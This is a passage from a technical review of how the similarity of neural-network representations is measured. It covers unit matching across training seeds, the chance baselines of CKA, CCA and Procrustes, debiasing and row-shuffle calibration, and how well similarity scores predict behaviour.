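Random networks match partly because both draw their initial filters from the same distribution. The more filters a layer has, the more likely each one is to have a near-duplicate in the other network, and at infinite width the two layers would contain the same units. Natural images also vary strongly along a few directions, such as overall brightness, and many random filters respond to these. Training moves the units away from their common starting distribution. An untrained pair is therefore a demanding baseline, and its score is not a chance level in the usual sense.

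Brown and colleagues also found that units correspond more closely when two networks share their early layers. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second and froze them, then trained the rest of the second from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks raised the matched correlation considerably, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision Transformer trained on ImageNet. In the ConvNeXt networks, it also became easier to feed one network's early activations directly into the other's later layers. The axes that later layers learn must therefore depend partly on the axes of the early ones. Both designs have residual connections, which may help to determine the later axes.

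### Comparing the native basis with rotated ones

Khosla and Williams used a rotated copy as the baseline instead of an untrained network. They kept one network's activations fixed, gradually applied a random rotation to the other's, and calculated the soft matching score at each step. Any rotation without a reflection consists of turns in separate planes, so one can apply a fraction α of it by making each turn α times as large. The units start in their native basis at α = 0 and have undergone the full random rotation at α = 1. If two seeds learn the same subspace with arbitrary axes, the score should be about the same at every α.

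The score was highest in the native basis and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers of ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and also when one of the networks was a VGG-16 or had trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Khosla and Williams conclude that the results support the convergent basis hypothesis, though they describe the bases as similar rather than identical. In *Privileged Representational Axes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues found the same advantage for native axes in vision networks, hearing networks and the sensory areas of the brain.

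### Whether the two baselines explain the disagreement

The results are compatible because the two comparisons use different baselines. Suppose that two untrained networks have a matched correlation of 0.5, with or without rotating one of them, and that after training the correlation is 0.4 in the native basis and 0.3 after a rotation. Brown and colleagues would find that training lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4. Khosla and Williams would compare only the trained values, 0.4 and 0.3, and find that the native axes match better than rotated ones.

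The matched correlation depends on how similar the two layers are overall and on how well their axes line up. Rotating a layer keeps its overall geometry the same, so any change in the score must come from the axes. Trained and untrained networks also differ in geometry, so the rotated copy is the better baseline for testing whether axes recur.

Higher match scores for native units than for rotated ones don't by themselves show that training made the axes recur. After a ReLU, for example, no unit in either network has a negative activation, and many activations are exactly zero. Rotating one network's activations produces mixtures without this pattern, so the native units could match better partly because their responses have the same general shape, even if they detect different things. Untrained ReLU networks could have the same advantage. Separating the effects of training from those of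 the architecture therefore requires measuring the gap between native and rotated scores both before and after training.

The dispute is also partly about how much similarity should count as convergence. Brown and colleagues ask whether networks reach a single common basis, which would require correlations near 1 between matched units, and the correlations in their networks are far lower. Khosla and Williams ask only whether the networks' axes match better than random axes would.

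### Twelve language models

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. They gave each model 627 sentences and recorded the residual stream after each block of layers, averaging over the words of each sentence. They left out the first token, and any final punctuation mark or special token, because these often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

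They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, making 12 pairs of models. For every unit in one model, they found the unit in the other with the highest absolute correlation on 60% of the sentences, then measured the two units' correlation on a held-out 20%. They repeated this in the other direction, averaged the results over four depths, and used ten random rotations for the baseline.

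The mean matched correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. All the pairs include the same Pythia model, so they are not independent tests.

The native score, measured on the units' own axes, is 0.27, but randomly chosen axes score 0.25, so only about 8% of the native score is attributable to the units' own axes. Random axes score this high probably partly because a few directions carry much of the variance in these layers, and almost any axis picks up some of it. Reporting only the native score would overstate how far the units correspond.

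The two Pythia-160M seeds had the highest native score of any pair, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing an architecture and training data evidently made the models more similar overall, without noticeably increasing the advantage of their native axes over random ones.

De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent, starting from the native basis, to find the rotation that maximised the matching score. On held-out sentences, this rotation scored far higher than the native basis for every pair. Most of what the models have in common therefore lies along directions that don't coincide with single units, which is why the researchers call the axes "partially canonical". In the vision and hearing networks that Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues studied, the native basis came much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language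 may require the same units to help represent many different features.

The native axes also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and brain activity in people reading the same sentences better than random axes did. The linguistic results bear on whether units correspond to anything a person would recognise, which is a separate question because units could recur across seeds without doing so.

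### How the axes change during training

De Varda and colleagues also compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They included both untrained networks and rotated copies for comparison. Before training, the native basis scored only 0.003 higher than a rotated one on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the gap had grown to 0.014, with a confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.018. Most of the increase came in the later part of training, after about 60 billion tokens.

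The matching score itself, by contrast, rose to a peak early in training in four of the five sizes, then fell and only partly recovered. The scores for rotated axes and for the best rotation did the same. Over much of training, then, the units of two seeds became less correlated while the advantage of the native axes slowly grew. This supports the view that Brown and colleagues' result and Khosla and Williams's can both be correct, but the evidence comes from the residual streams of language models and doesn't settle the question for wide image classifiers.

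The researchers also tracked a rotation-invariant form of RSA. In the two largest sizes, it increased throughout training, even while the matching score was falling. Someone tracking only RSA would have seen these pairs of seeds become steadily more alike and missed the decline in unit matching.

### Why difficult tasks might lead to the same units

Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* develops Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so networks that succeed should resemble one another. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which harder tasks made the dynamics more similar across seeds even though the weights became more different.

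The argument about creases assumes that two networks agree, up to a linear map, at two adjacent layers. A second theorem assumes agreement only at a late layer. Each activation in that layer is a weighted sum of the nonlinear responses of units in the previous layer. If both networks produce the same sums, and neither has redundant units, then the individual terms must generally pair up, so the units match. The same reasoning then applies to the layer before, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

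In real networks the agreement is only approximate. For that case they derive a lower bound on the share of units in an earlier layer that must match:

1 − E²(L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)²*p*)

E is the mismatch at the late layer, *p* is the number of units in the earlier layer, and θ is how accurate a match must be to count, with 1 meaning exact. Each factor L limits how much the mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. For example, with five steps, L = 2, an earlier layer of 64 units and θ = 0.9, at least 84% of the units must match if E is 0.01. If E is 0.1, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real architectures, so nobody yet knows whether trained networks are close enough for the bound to be useful.

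The theorem also assumes that trained networks have no redundant units, and that training doesn't steer the weights towards a set of exceptional cases in which the argument fails. These cases would have zero probability if weights were spread evenly over all possible values, but training doesn't spread them evenly. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect a problem here, and leave the question to future work.

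They argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They point out that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. But Raghu and colleagues found that 25 directions nearly sufficed for a 512-unit layer, which hints at considerable redundancy, although those directions could still depend on many units. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with an optimistic reading of the theory. Units in GPT-2's MLP layers have their own nonlinearities, so the theory should apply to them, but only a small share recur across seeds.

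The theory doesn't predict that wider networks will match better. In the earlier example of a task that requires 48 units, the share of units guaranteed to match falls from 75% to about 2% when the layer is made 32 times as wide. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that matched correlation hardly changes with width.

Yamins and Nayebi find support for the theory in experiments by Thobani and colleagues (2025) on AlexNet-like networks with different seeds. Before each nonlinearity, the activations of one network were close to a linear map of the other's. After the nonlinearity the fit was much worse, and the next layer's weights improved it again. Yamins and Nayebi take the divergence as a sign that the networks really use their nonlinearities. It also suggests that many units don't match. If the agreement before a ReLU came from units that correspond one to one, apart from positive rescaling,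 it would survive the ReLU.

The guarantees for individual units don't cover the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity of its own. Yamins and Nayebi think this is why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), who tested the residual stream, found no privileged axes in vision Transformers. De Varda and colleagues did find a small effect there, which must have another cause. They suggest the optimiser Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the native axes differently from other directions. If a residual unit receives most of its input from a few MLP units, and those recur across seeds, the residual unit could inherit their responses. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

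### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Using sparse autoencoder features instead of units doesn't remove the dependence on seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features.

When researchers compare autoencoder features between two model seeds, they also need to know how well features match between two autoencoders trained on the same model. If only 40% of features recur on the same model, for example, then finding 35% across two model seeds would suggest that the models differ very little.

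## How sample size, width and layer search inflate scores

The rotation-invariant measures also need a reference point, because they can give high scores to unrelated representations. A measure's score for unrelated representations is called its null baseline. For two layers of 1,000 units each, compared on 1,000 inputs, the null baseline of CKA is about 0.5.

### The CKA of two random matrices

Suppose X and Y each have *n* rows and *d* columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), and we can estimate each part in turn (ignoring centring, which only changes *n* to *n* − 1):

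1. The numerator adds up *d*² squared dot products, one for each pair of units. Each dot product is a sum of *n* random terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages *n*. The numerator is therefore about *d*²*n*.
2. ‖XᵀX‖² also adds up *d*² squared dot products, but *d* of them compare a unit with itself. Those dot products are about *n*, so their squares are about *n*². The rest average *n*, as before. The total is about *dn*² + *d*²*n*, or *dn*(*n* + *d*).
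3. ‖YᵀY‖² has the same size, so the denominator is about *dn*(*n* + *d*).

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ *d*²*n* / (*dn*(*n* + *d*)) = *d*/(*n* + *d*).

With 1,000 units, this is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 for 10,000. When the widths are equal, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote from earlier work becomes *d*/(*n* + *d* + 1), which gives nearly the same values.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić reach a compatible result in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They prove that the squared covariances between the units of two such layers add up to *d*²/(*n* − 1) on average, and conclude that the null baseline of CKA is of order *d*/*n*. The ratio *d*/*n* is a good approximation when inputs far outnumber units. For 1,000 units and 10,000 inputs, it gives 0.10 instead of 0.09. For 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, it gives 1, so we need the full formula when the two numbers are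 close.

The null baseline depends heavily on how a convolutional layer's activations are laid out. Flattened, the 16-by-16 layer with 64 channels has 16,384 columns, and its baseline on 1,000 images would be about 0.94. With one column per channel, each position in each image becomes a row, which gives 256,000 rows. The baseline is then far lower, though not as low as it would be with 256,000 independent rows, because neighbouring positions in an image aren't independent.

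The formula assumes that a layer varies equally in all directions, which trained layers don't. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂, …, the same calculation gives γ/(*n* + γ), where

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This quantity, the participation ratio, measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. In the earlier example, a layer with one direction of variance 10 and 99 of variance 1, γ is about 60, so the baseline on 1,000 inputs is 0.06 instead of 0.09. When a few directions dominate a layer, its scores are inflated less than its width suggests.

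Inflation also affects related networks. Suppose each unit has a correlation of 0.5 with one unit in the other network and no correlation with the rest. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With *n* inputs and *d* units per layer, it is about (*d* + 0.25*n*)/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.625 for 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA in this kind of example approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the true relationship. A study that finds wider networks more alike across seeds therefore has to rule out that width alone raised the scores.

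### Chance scores for CCA and Procrustes distance

CCA has a higher null baseline than CKA. A random *d*-dimensional subspace captures *d*/(*n* − 1) of any given direction on average, so the mean squared correlation has a baseline of *d*/(*n* − 1). The baseline for the mean correlation is higher, and is about 0.85√(*d*/*n*) when *d* is much smaller than *n*. The Procrustes cosine has about the same baseline in that case.

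The table gives approximate scores for two random layers with 1,000 units each, calculated from standard results about large random matrices:

| Inputs | CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes cosine | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.35 |

Kornblith and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers the perfect CCA score in the first row. Procrustes distance should be 1.41 for uncorrelated layers, but on 1,000 inputs it is half that.

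SVCCA's baseline depends on how many directions truncation keeps. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, this baseline hardly changed with width because they kept a small, fixed number of directions. The usual 99% rule would keep most of the directions in random data like this, so SVCCA would have much the same problem as CCA.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks to compare, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Even if the networks share nothing, some pairs will score higher than others by chance, and a larger search will usually find a higher maximum.

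If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so real searches involve fewer independent attempts than this. Gröger and colleagues show that even without independence, the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log *M*), where σ measures the spread of the chance scores and *M* is the number of pairs.

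The increase is therefore slow, and it is small in absolute terms when enough inputs keep σ small. It still matters when comparing shallow models with deep ones, particularly since deeper models also tend to be wider. In a simulation with random layers eight times as wide as the number of inputs, the best CKA score was consistently higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

Comparisons between seeds can usually avoid this problem. If both networks have the same architecture, a researcher can decide in advance to compare layer 5 with layer 5.

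### Debiased CKA

CKA's inflation comes from the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, so it is always positive, and for random data it averages *d*. The products of the two networks' *n* diagonal entries therefore add about *nd*² to CKA's numerator. This is the entire expected numerator, because the off-diagonal entries are as likely to be negative as positive and their products cancel on average.

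Debiased CKA removes the diagonal in three steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix for each network and set its diagonal to zero.
2. Centre what remains. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract its row's total and its column's total, each divided by *n* − 2, and add the grand total divided by (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
3. Apply the CKA formula to the two resulting matrices.

The divisors in the second step account for the missing diagonal. This method uses the unbiased estimator of HSIC derived by Song and colleagues, which Kornblith and colleagues substituted into CKA in an updated version of their paper. Unlike ordinary CKA, the debiased score can be negative, and it varies around zero for unrelated data.

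Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The debiased score stayed near zero. The ordinary score rose with the number of columns, from roughly 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula for unequal widths.

They then compared two image classifiers with recordings of people looking at the same pictures. With 720 pictures and brain scans (fMRI), ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct data than after shuffling the rows of one matrix so that they no longer corresponded to the rows of the other. With magnetic recordings (MEG), the two scores did not differ. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered scans. Only the debiased scores reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble early layers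 and later areas resemble later layers.

### When only some of the units are recorded

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that debiased CKA can also be too low, because it corrects for a limited sample of inputs but not for a limited sample of units. Limited samples of units are normal in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the cells in a region.

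To see why, imagine recording two separate sets of cells from the same region. The numerator of CKA compares cells in one set with cells in the other. The denominator compares each set with itself, so it includes every cell's comparison with itself, and these terms are large. If there are few cells, they make up much of the denominator and pull the score down. For *p* and *q* recorded units, the debiased score is approximately the true CKA divided by

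√((1 + (γ_X − 1)/*p*)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/*q*)),

where γ_X and γ_Y are the participation ratios of the full populations. With 200 units recorded from each of two identical populations that have a participation ratio of 300, the score is about 0.40 when it should be 1.

Chun and colleagues remove the comparisons of a unit with itself and of an input with itself. They tested this on recordings from monkeys' visual cortex by splitting the electrodes in one region into two groups, which should have a CKA of 1. Their estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were much lower. They also criticise Murphy and colleagues for treating a score of zero on random matrices as evidence that debiasing removes the effect of the number of units. A true value of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so random matrices can't reveal whether having few units shrinks the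 score.

A researcher comparing two seeds of an artificial network can normally record every unit, so debiased CKA is usually more suitable. The further correction is useful if memory limits prevent recording every channel, or if the question is about a hypothetical larger population from which the layer's units are a sample. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations of related layers, the further correction gave scores near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA.

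### Calibrating a score with row shuffles

Both corrections apply only to CKA (or closely related measures), and neither allows for a search over layers. Gröger and colleagues propose a more general method that estimates the null baseline from the data. For a single pair of layers, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score for the two matrices in their correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix at random and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
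3. Put the original score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. If the original score is no higher than the threshold, set the calibrated score to zero. Otherwise, compute (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), so that a perfect score stays at 1.

Shuffling rows leaves each network's width and variances unchanged, so the shuffled scores contain the same inflation as the original. In the example where 1,000 inputs raised the CKA from 0.25 to 0.625, the shuffled scores would be close to 0.5. Calibrating gives (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the true value. In practice the result would be slightly lower, because the threshold is slightly above the average shuffled score. In the researchers' simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

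If the reported result is the highest-scoring of many pairs of layers, the shuffled scores have to come from the same search. The researcher applies one shuffle to all the layers of one network, recomputes the score for every pair, and records the highest. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a threshold for the maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest score isn't enough. In the simulations, scores chosen this way still rise with depth.

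Calibrating CKA takes little compute because each shuffle only rearranges the entries of a Gram matrix that the researcher has already computed. Calibration with 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. CCA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance take longer to calibrate because they need a new matrix decomposition after every shuffle.

If there is no relationship, the chance of a score above the threshold is at most 5%, provided that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not interchangeable, so the researcher would have to shuffle whole videos. For the same reason, the researcher would have to shuffle whole images when a convolutional layer has one row per position.

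### Whether larger models converge

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between image and text models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the main comparison with calibration, using 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. The widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times the number of inputs, and each pair's score was the best over all layers.

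Besides the global measures, they compared the models' nearest neighbours. For each input, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever their width.

The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's performance:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
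|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration removed most of the trend in the global measures but hardly affected the trend in shared neighbours. Even after calibration, every pair of models scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. The models also shared neighbours but not the exact distances between them. RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, which is sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours, was near 1 before calibration and near 0 after it. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on a common global geometry.

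*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the second half of this conclusion. It shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, which leaves global convergence an open question. Calibration could hide a real relationship. Suppose, for example, that one pair of layers scores 0.4 where chance would give 0.1, and another scores 0.5 where chance would give 0.5. The highest score and the threshold are both about 0.5, so the calibrated result is about zero, even though the first pair is clearly related. The result for debiased CKA also gives the objection some support, because debiasing has already removed the effect of width on each pair. The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 therefore probably comes mostly from how calibration treats the maximum.

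*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their results are hard to interpret. I think the evidence that models increasingly agree on neighbours is fairly strong, and the evidence against global convergence is much weaker. Neither result overturns the high CKA scores between seeds of small image classifiers, because a layer with 64 units has a null baseline below 0.01 on 10,000 images.

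Similarity can also depend on the training data, which is a real difference between networks, not a measurement error. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate samples from the same source and measured how well neighbours in one predicted neighbours in the other. Noisier training data made the networks less alike. Similarity was lowest when there were just enough training examples for the network to fit them exactly, and higher with fewer or more.

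For two simple linear networks, the correlation between the directions they learn is *r*/(*r* + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1, where *r* is the signal-to-noise ratio and α is the number of training examples per input dimension. With *r* = 5, the correlation is 0.83 at α = 2 but 0.33 at α = 1.1.

These results are only indirect evidence about the effect of seeds. Networks trained from different seeds normally share their training data, including its errors, while Umar and Laio gave each network different data and started their pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from the same initial weights. Still, the results suggest that the similarity between two training runs may depend on the amount and quality of the data as well as on the architecture.

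### What a row shuffle cannot show

A score above the shuffled ones is evidence that the two networks' responses to the same inputs are related. The relationship may be trivial, such as a shared response to brightness, which even untrained networks can have. In one of Gröger and colleagues' simulations, unrelated random networks given the same random inputs had a calibrated CKA of zero. Natural images, however, have much more structure for such networks to respond to.

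A row shuffle also cannot show that units correspond. Shuffling reorders the rows of a matrix and rotation mixes its columns, so their order doesn't matter. If we rotate one network's units, its CKA with the other network stays the same, and so does every shuffled score. The threshold and the calibrated score therefore don't change either. The same is true of SVCCA and Procrustes distance.

Calibrating a unit-matching score is more informative than calibrating SVCCA, CKA or Procrustes distance, because the unit-matching score changes when the units rotate. If the researcher repeats the search for matching units after every shuffle, the threshold accounts for chance matches. But a rotated network can also exceed this threshold, so the comparison with rotated copies is still necessary.

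## What a similarity score says about what a network computes

A high similarity score is some evidence that two networks compute the same thing, because simple predictions from one network's layer then tend to agree with the same predictions from the other's. But a score above the row-shuffle threshold isn't enough to show that they do. A low score is poor evidence that the networks compute different things, since two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a CKA close to 0.

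### CKA and CCA as agreement between predictions

A linear readout predicts some property of each input from a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's units. For example, the target value could be 1 for pictures of animals and 0 for everything else. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that CKA and CCA measure how closely such predictions from two networks agree, averaged over many possible targets.

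They choose the weights that maximize

(1/*n*) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the target, and the second is a penalty that depends on the matrix G. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = (1/*n*)G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the predictions are

Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/*n*) XG⁻¹Xᵀ.

The second network's predictions are K_Y z, and the dot product of the two sets of predictions is zᵀK_X K_Y z. This multiplies each entry of K_X K_Y by zᵢzⱼ and sums over all pairs of inputs. If the target values are random and uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, then zᵢzⱼ averages 1 when *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. The average agreement is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries, tr(K_X K_Y).

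The choice of penalty determines which measure results:

- If G is a multiple of the identity, it penalises large weights, and K_X is a multiple of the Gram matrix XXᵀ. Dividing the average agreement by the size of each network's own predictions gives linear CKA.
- If G is the covariance matrix XᵀX/*n*, it penalises large predictions, and K_X is the projection onto the layer's subspace. For layers with the same number of dimensions, the same division gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

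The CCA readout is ordinary least-squares regression, trained to completion. The CKA readout makes the same predictions as a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, which are proportional to XXᵀz for a target z. In the running example, regression recovers the target x1 + x2 exactly from either the original or the stretched matrix. After one gradient step, the original matrix still gives a multiple of x1 + x2, but the stretched one gives a multiple of 9x1 + x2. The cosine of the angle between these predictions is 0.78, which is also the CKA of the two matrices.

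Procrustes distance isn't an average of this kind, but Harvey and colleagues relate it to one. Scale K_X and K_Y so that each has a trace of 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the layers (transformed to match the chosen penalty), and let D² be the average squared distance between the two networks' predictions. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R measures how many directions K_X − K_Y effectively involves and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small distance between predictions. The converse fails when R is large, which is why Harvey and colleagues call Procrustes the stricter measure.

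D can be small even when the predictions are uncorrelated. Suppose each layer has 50 equally strong directions and the layers share none of them. The Procrustes distance is then at its maximum of √2, but R is 100 and D is only 0.2. D is small here because the predictions are small. CKA, which corrects for their size, is 0.

### Readable information and used information

The average over targets gives equal weight to every way of assigning values to the inputs, including meaningless ones. A researcher usually cares about a few particular tasks, and the average may be misleading for those. For example, the original matrix and the matrix with columns x1 and x3 have a CKA of 0.5. Their predictions agree perfectly when the target is x1, but when the target is x2, the original predicts it perfectly and the other matrix cannot predict it at all. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and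 worst cases, which are 1 and 0 here, and for averages over a chosen set of targets.

The information about x2 is still there in the second case, because multiplying x1 by x3 for each input gives x2 (up to scale). A nonlinear readout could therefore recover it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. These two matrices are similar by that definition because both distinguish all four inputs. The definition doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract, whereas CKA and CCA measure only what a linear readout can extract.

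A network also does not necessarily use all the information a readout could extract from it. Harvey and colleagues say decoding accuracy may be an imperfect proxy for function. They cite recurrent networks with different architectures that solved the same task with similar dynamics but arranged their activations differently. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) cites Hayne and colleagues (2024), who found that common similarity measures can reflect linearly readable information more closely than the information a network uses.

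A perfect score also does not guarantee that two networks give the same output. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that a measure that ignores column order is unsuitable for comparing outputs. If one classifier labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", while another labels them correctly, their outputs differ only in column order and have a CKA of 1. Two networks with identical activations in their last hidden layer can also give opposite answers if their final weights differ. According to the survey, different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs do not show whether the representations are similar.

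### Testing scores against accuracy

Ding and colleagues proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They first tested Procrustes distance, CKA and several forms of CCA, but not SVCCA, in two simple tests on the language model BERT. PWCCA performed best of the CCA measures.

The first test compared every layer of one network with every layer of another that differed only in its pretraining seed, and averaged the results over five pairs of networks. PWCCA did badly, placing the seventh layers of the two networks further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other network's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

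In the second test, the researchers deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original. They counted a change as detectable once this distance exceeded the distance between two versions of the layer trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the layer's activations to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. The probe was 80% accurate with all the components of BERT's last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

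| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two networks trained from different random seeds. This is because CKA gives heavy weight to high-variance directions.

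Neither test settles which measure is best, because the first is valid only if differences between seeds don't matter. Ding and colleagues therefore built benchmarks that compare scores with measured behaviour. For each benchmark, they collected many representations and chose the most accurate as a reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between the representations' distances from this reference and their differences from it in accuracy. Some of the results follow.

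| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat a word-matching shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
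| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Each measure ranks first in two rows. Procrustes distance is the most consistent because it is rarely far behind the top measure. It also has the highest average across the language benchmarks (0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA).

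The correlations vary much more between rows than between measures. All three measures track accuracy well when the representations come from different layers or have lost components, which are large changes. The correlations are much weaker in the last four rows, where only the seed varies. The strongest of these are for 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, whose accuracy on the difficult sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers computed the similarity scores on ordinary sentences, so the scores picked up some differences that the models' behaviour on those sentences wouldn't reveal. PWCCA's strong response to seeds in the first test was therefore not all noise. For 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corruption, however, the scores barely predicted which seeds would differ in accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the harder benchmarks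 may have varied too little to detect.

### What counts as a difference in behaviour

Two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so comparing their accuracy is a crude way to compare their behaviour. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that also compares individual predictions. It covers 24 similarity measures, including SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes distance and unit matching, on 14 architectures for images, text and graphs.

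Two of its six tests use ten networks per dataset that differ only in their training seed. One compares similarity scores with differences in accuracy, and the other with differences in individual predictions. Three more tests train groups of networks differently and check whether a measure rates members of the same group as more alike than members of different groups:

- One varies how many of the training labels are random.
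- One plants a clue to the correct label in the training data and varies how reliable the clue is.
- One varies how much the training data has been distorted to make the networks more robust.

The last test checks whether layers that are further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

A measure that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. For example, two groups of networks trained with different amounts of distortion might be equally accurate on ordinary inputs. A measure would then do well on the distortion test by separating the groups, but on an accuracy test by treating them as the same. Accuracy tests can mislead because a difference in predictions may come from the final classifier rather than the representation under study. Comparisons of groups have a different weakness, which is that they assume different training produced different representations. The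 comparison of 35 vision models by Wu and colleagues depends on a similar assumption. It shows that CKA and unit matching can identify a model's architecture and training method, but it doesn't show that they can predict its behaviour.

### Moving 1% of the inputs

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) found that moving some of the points in a representation can change the CKA score without changing what a classifier can do with the representation.

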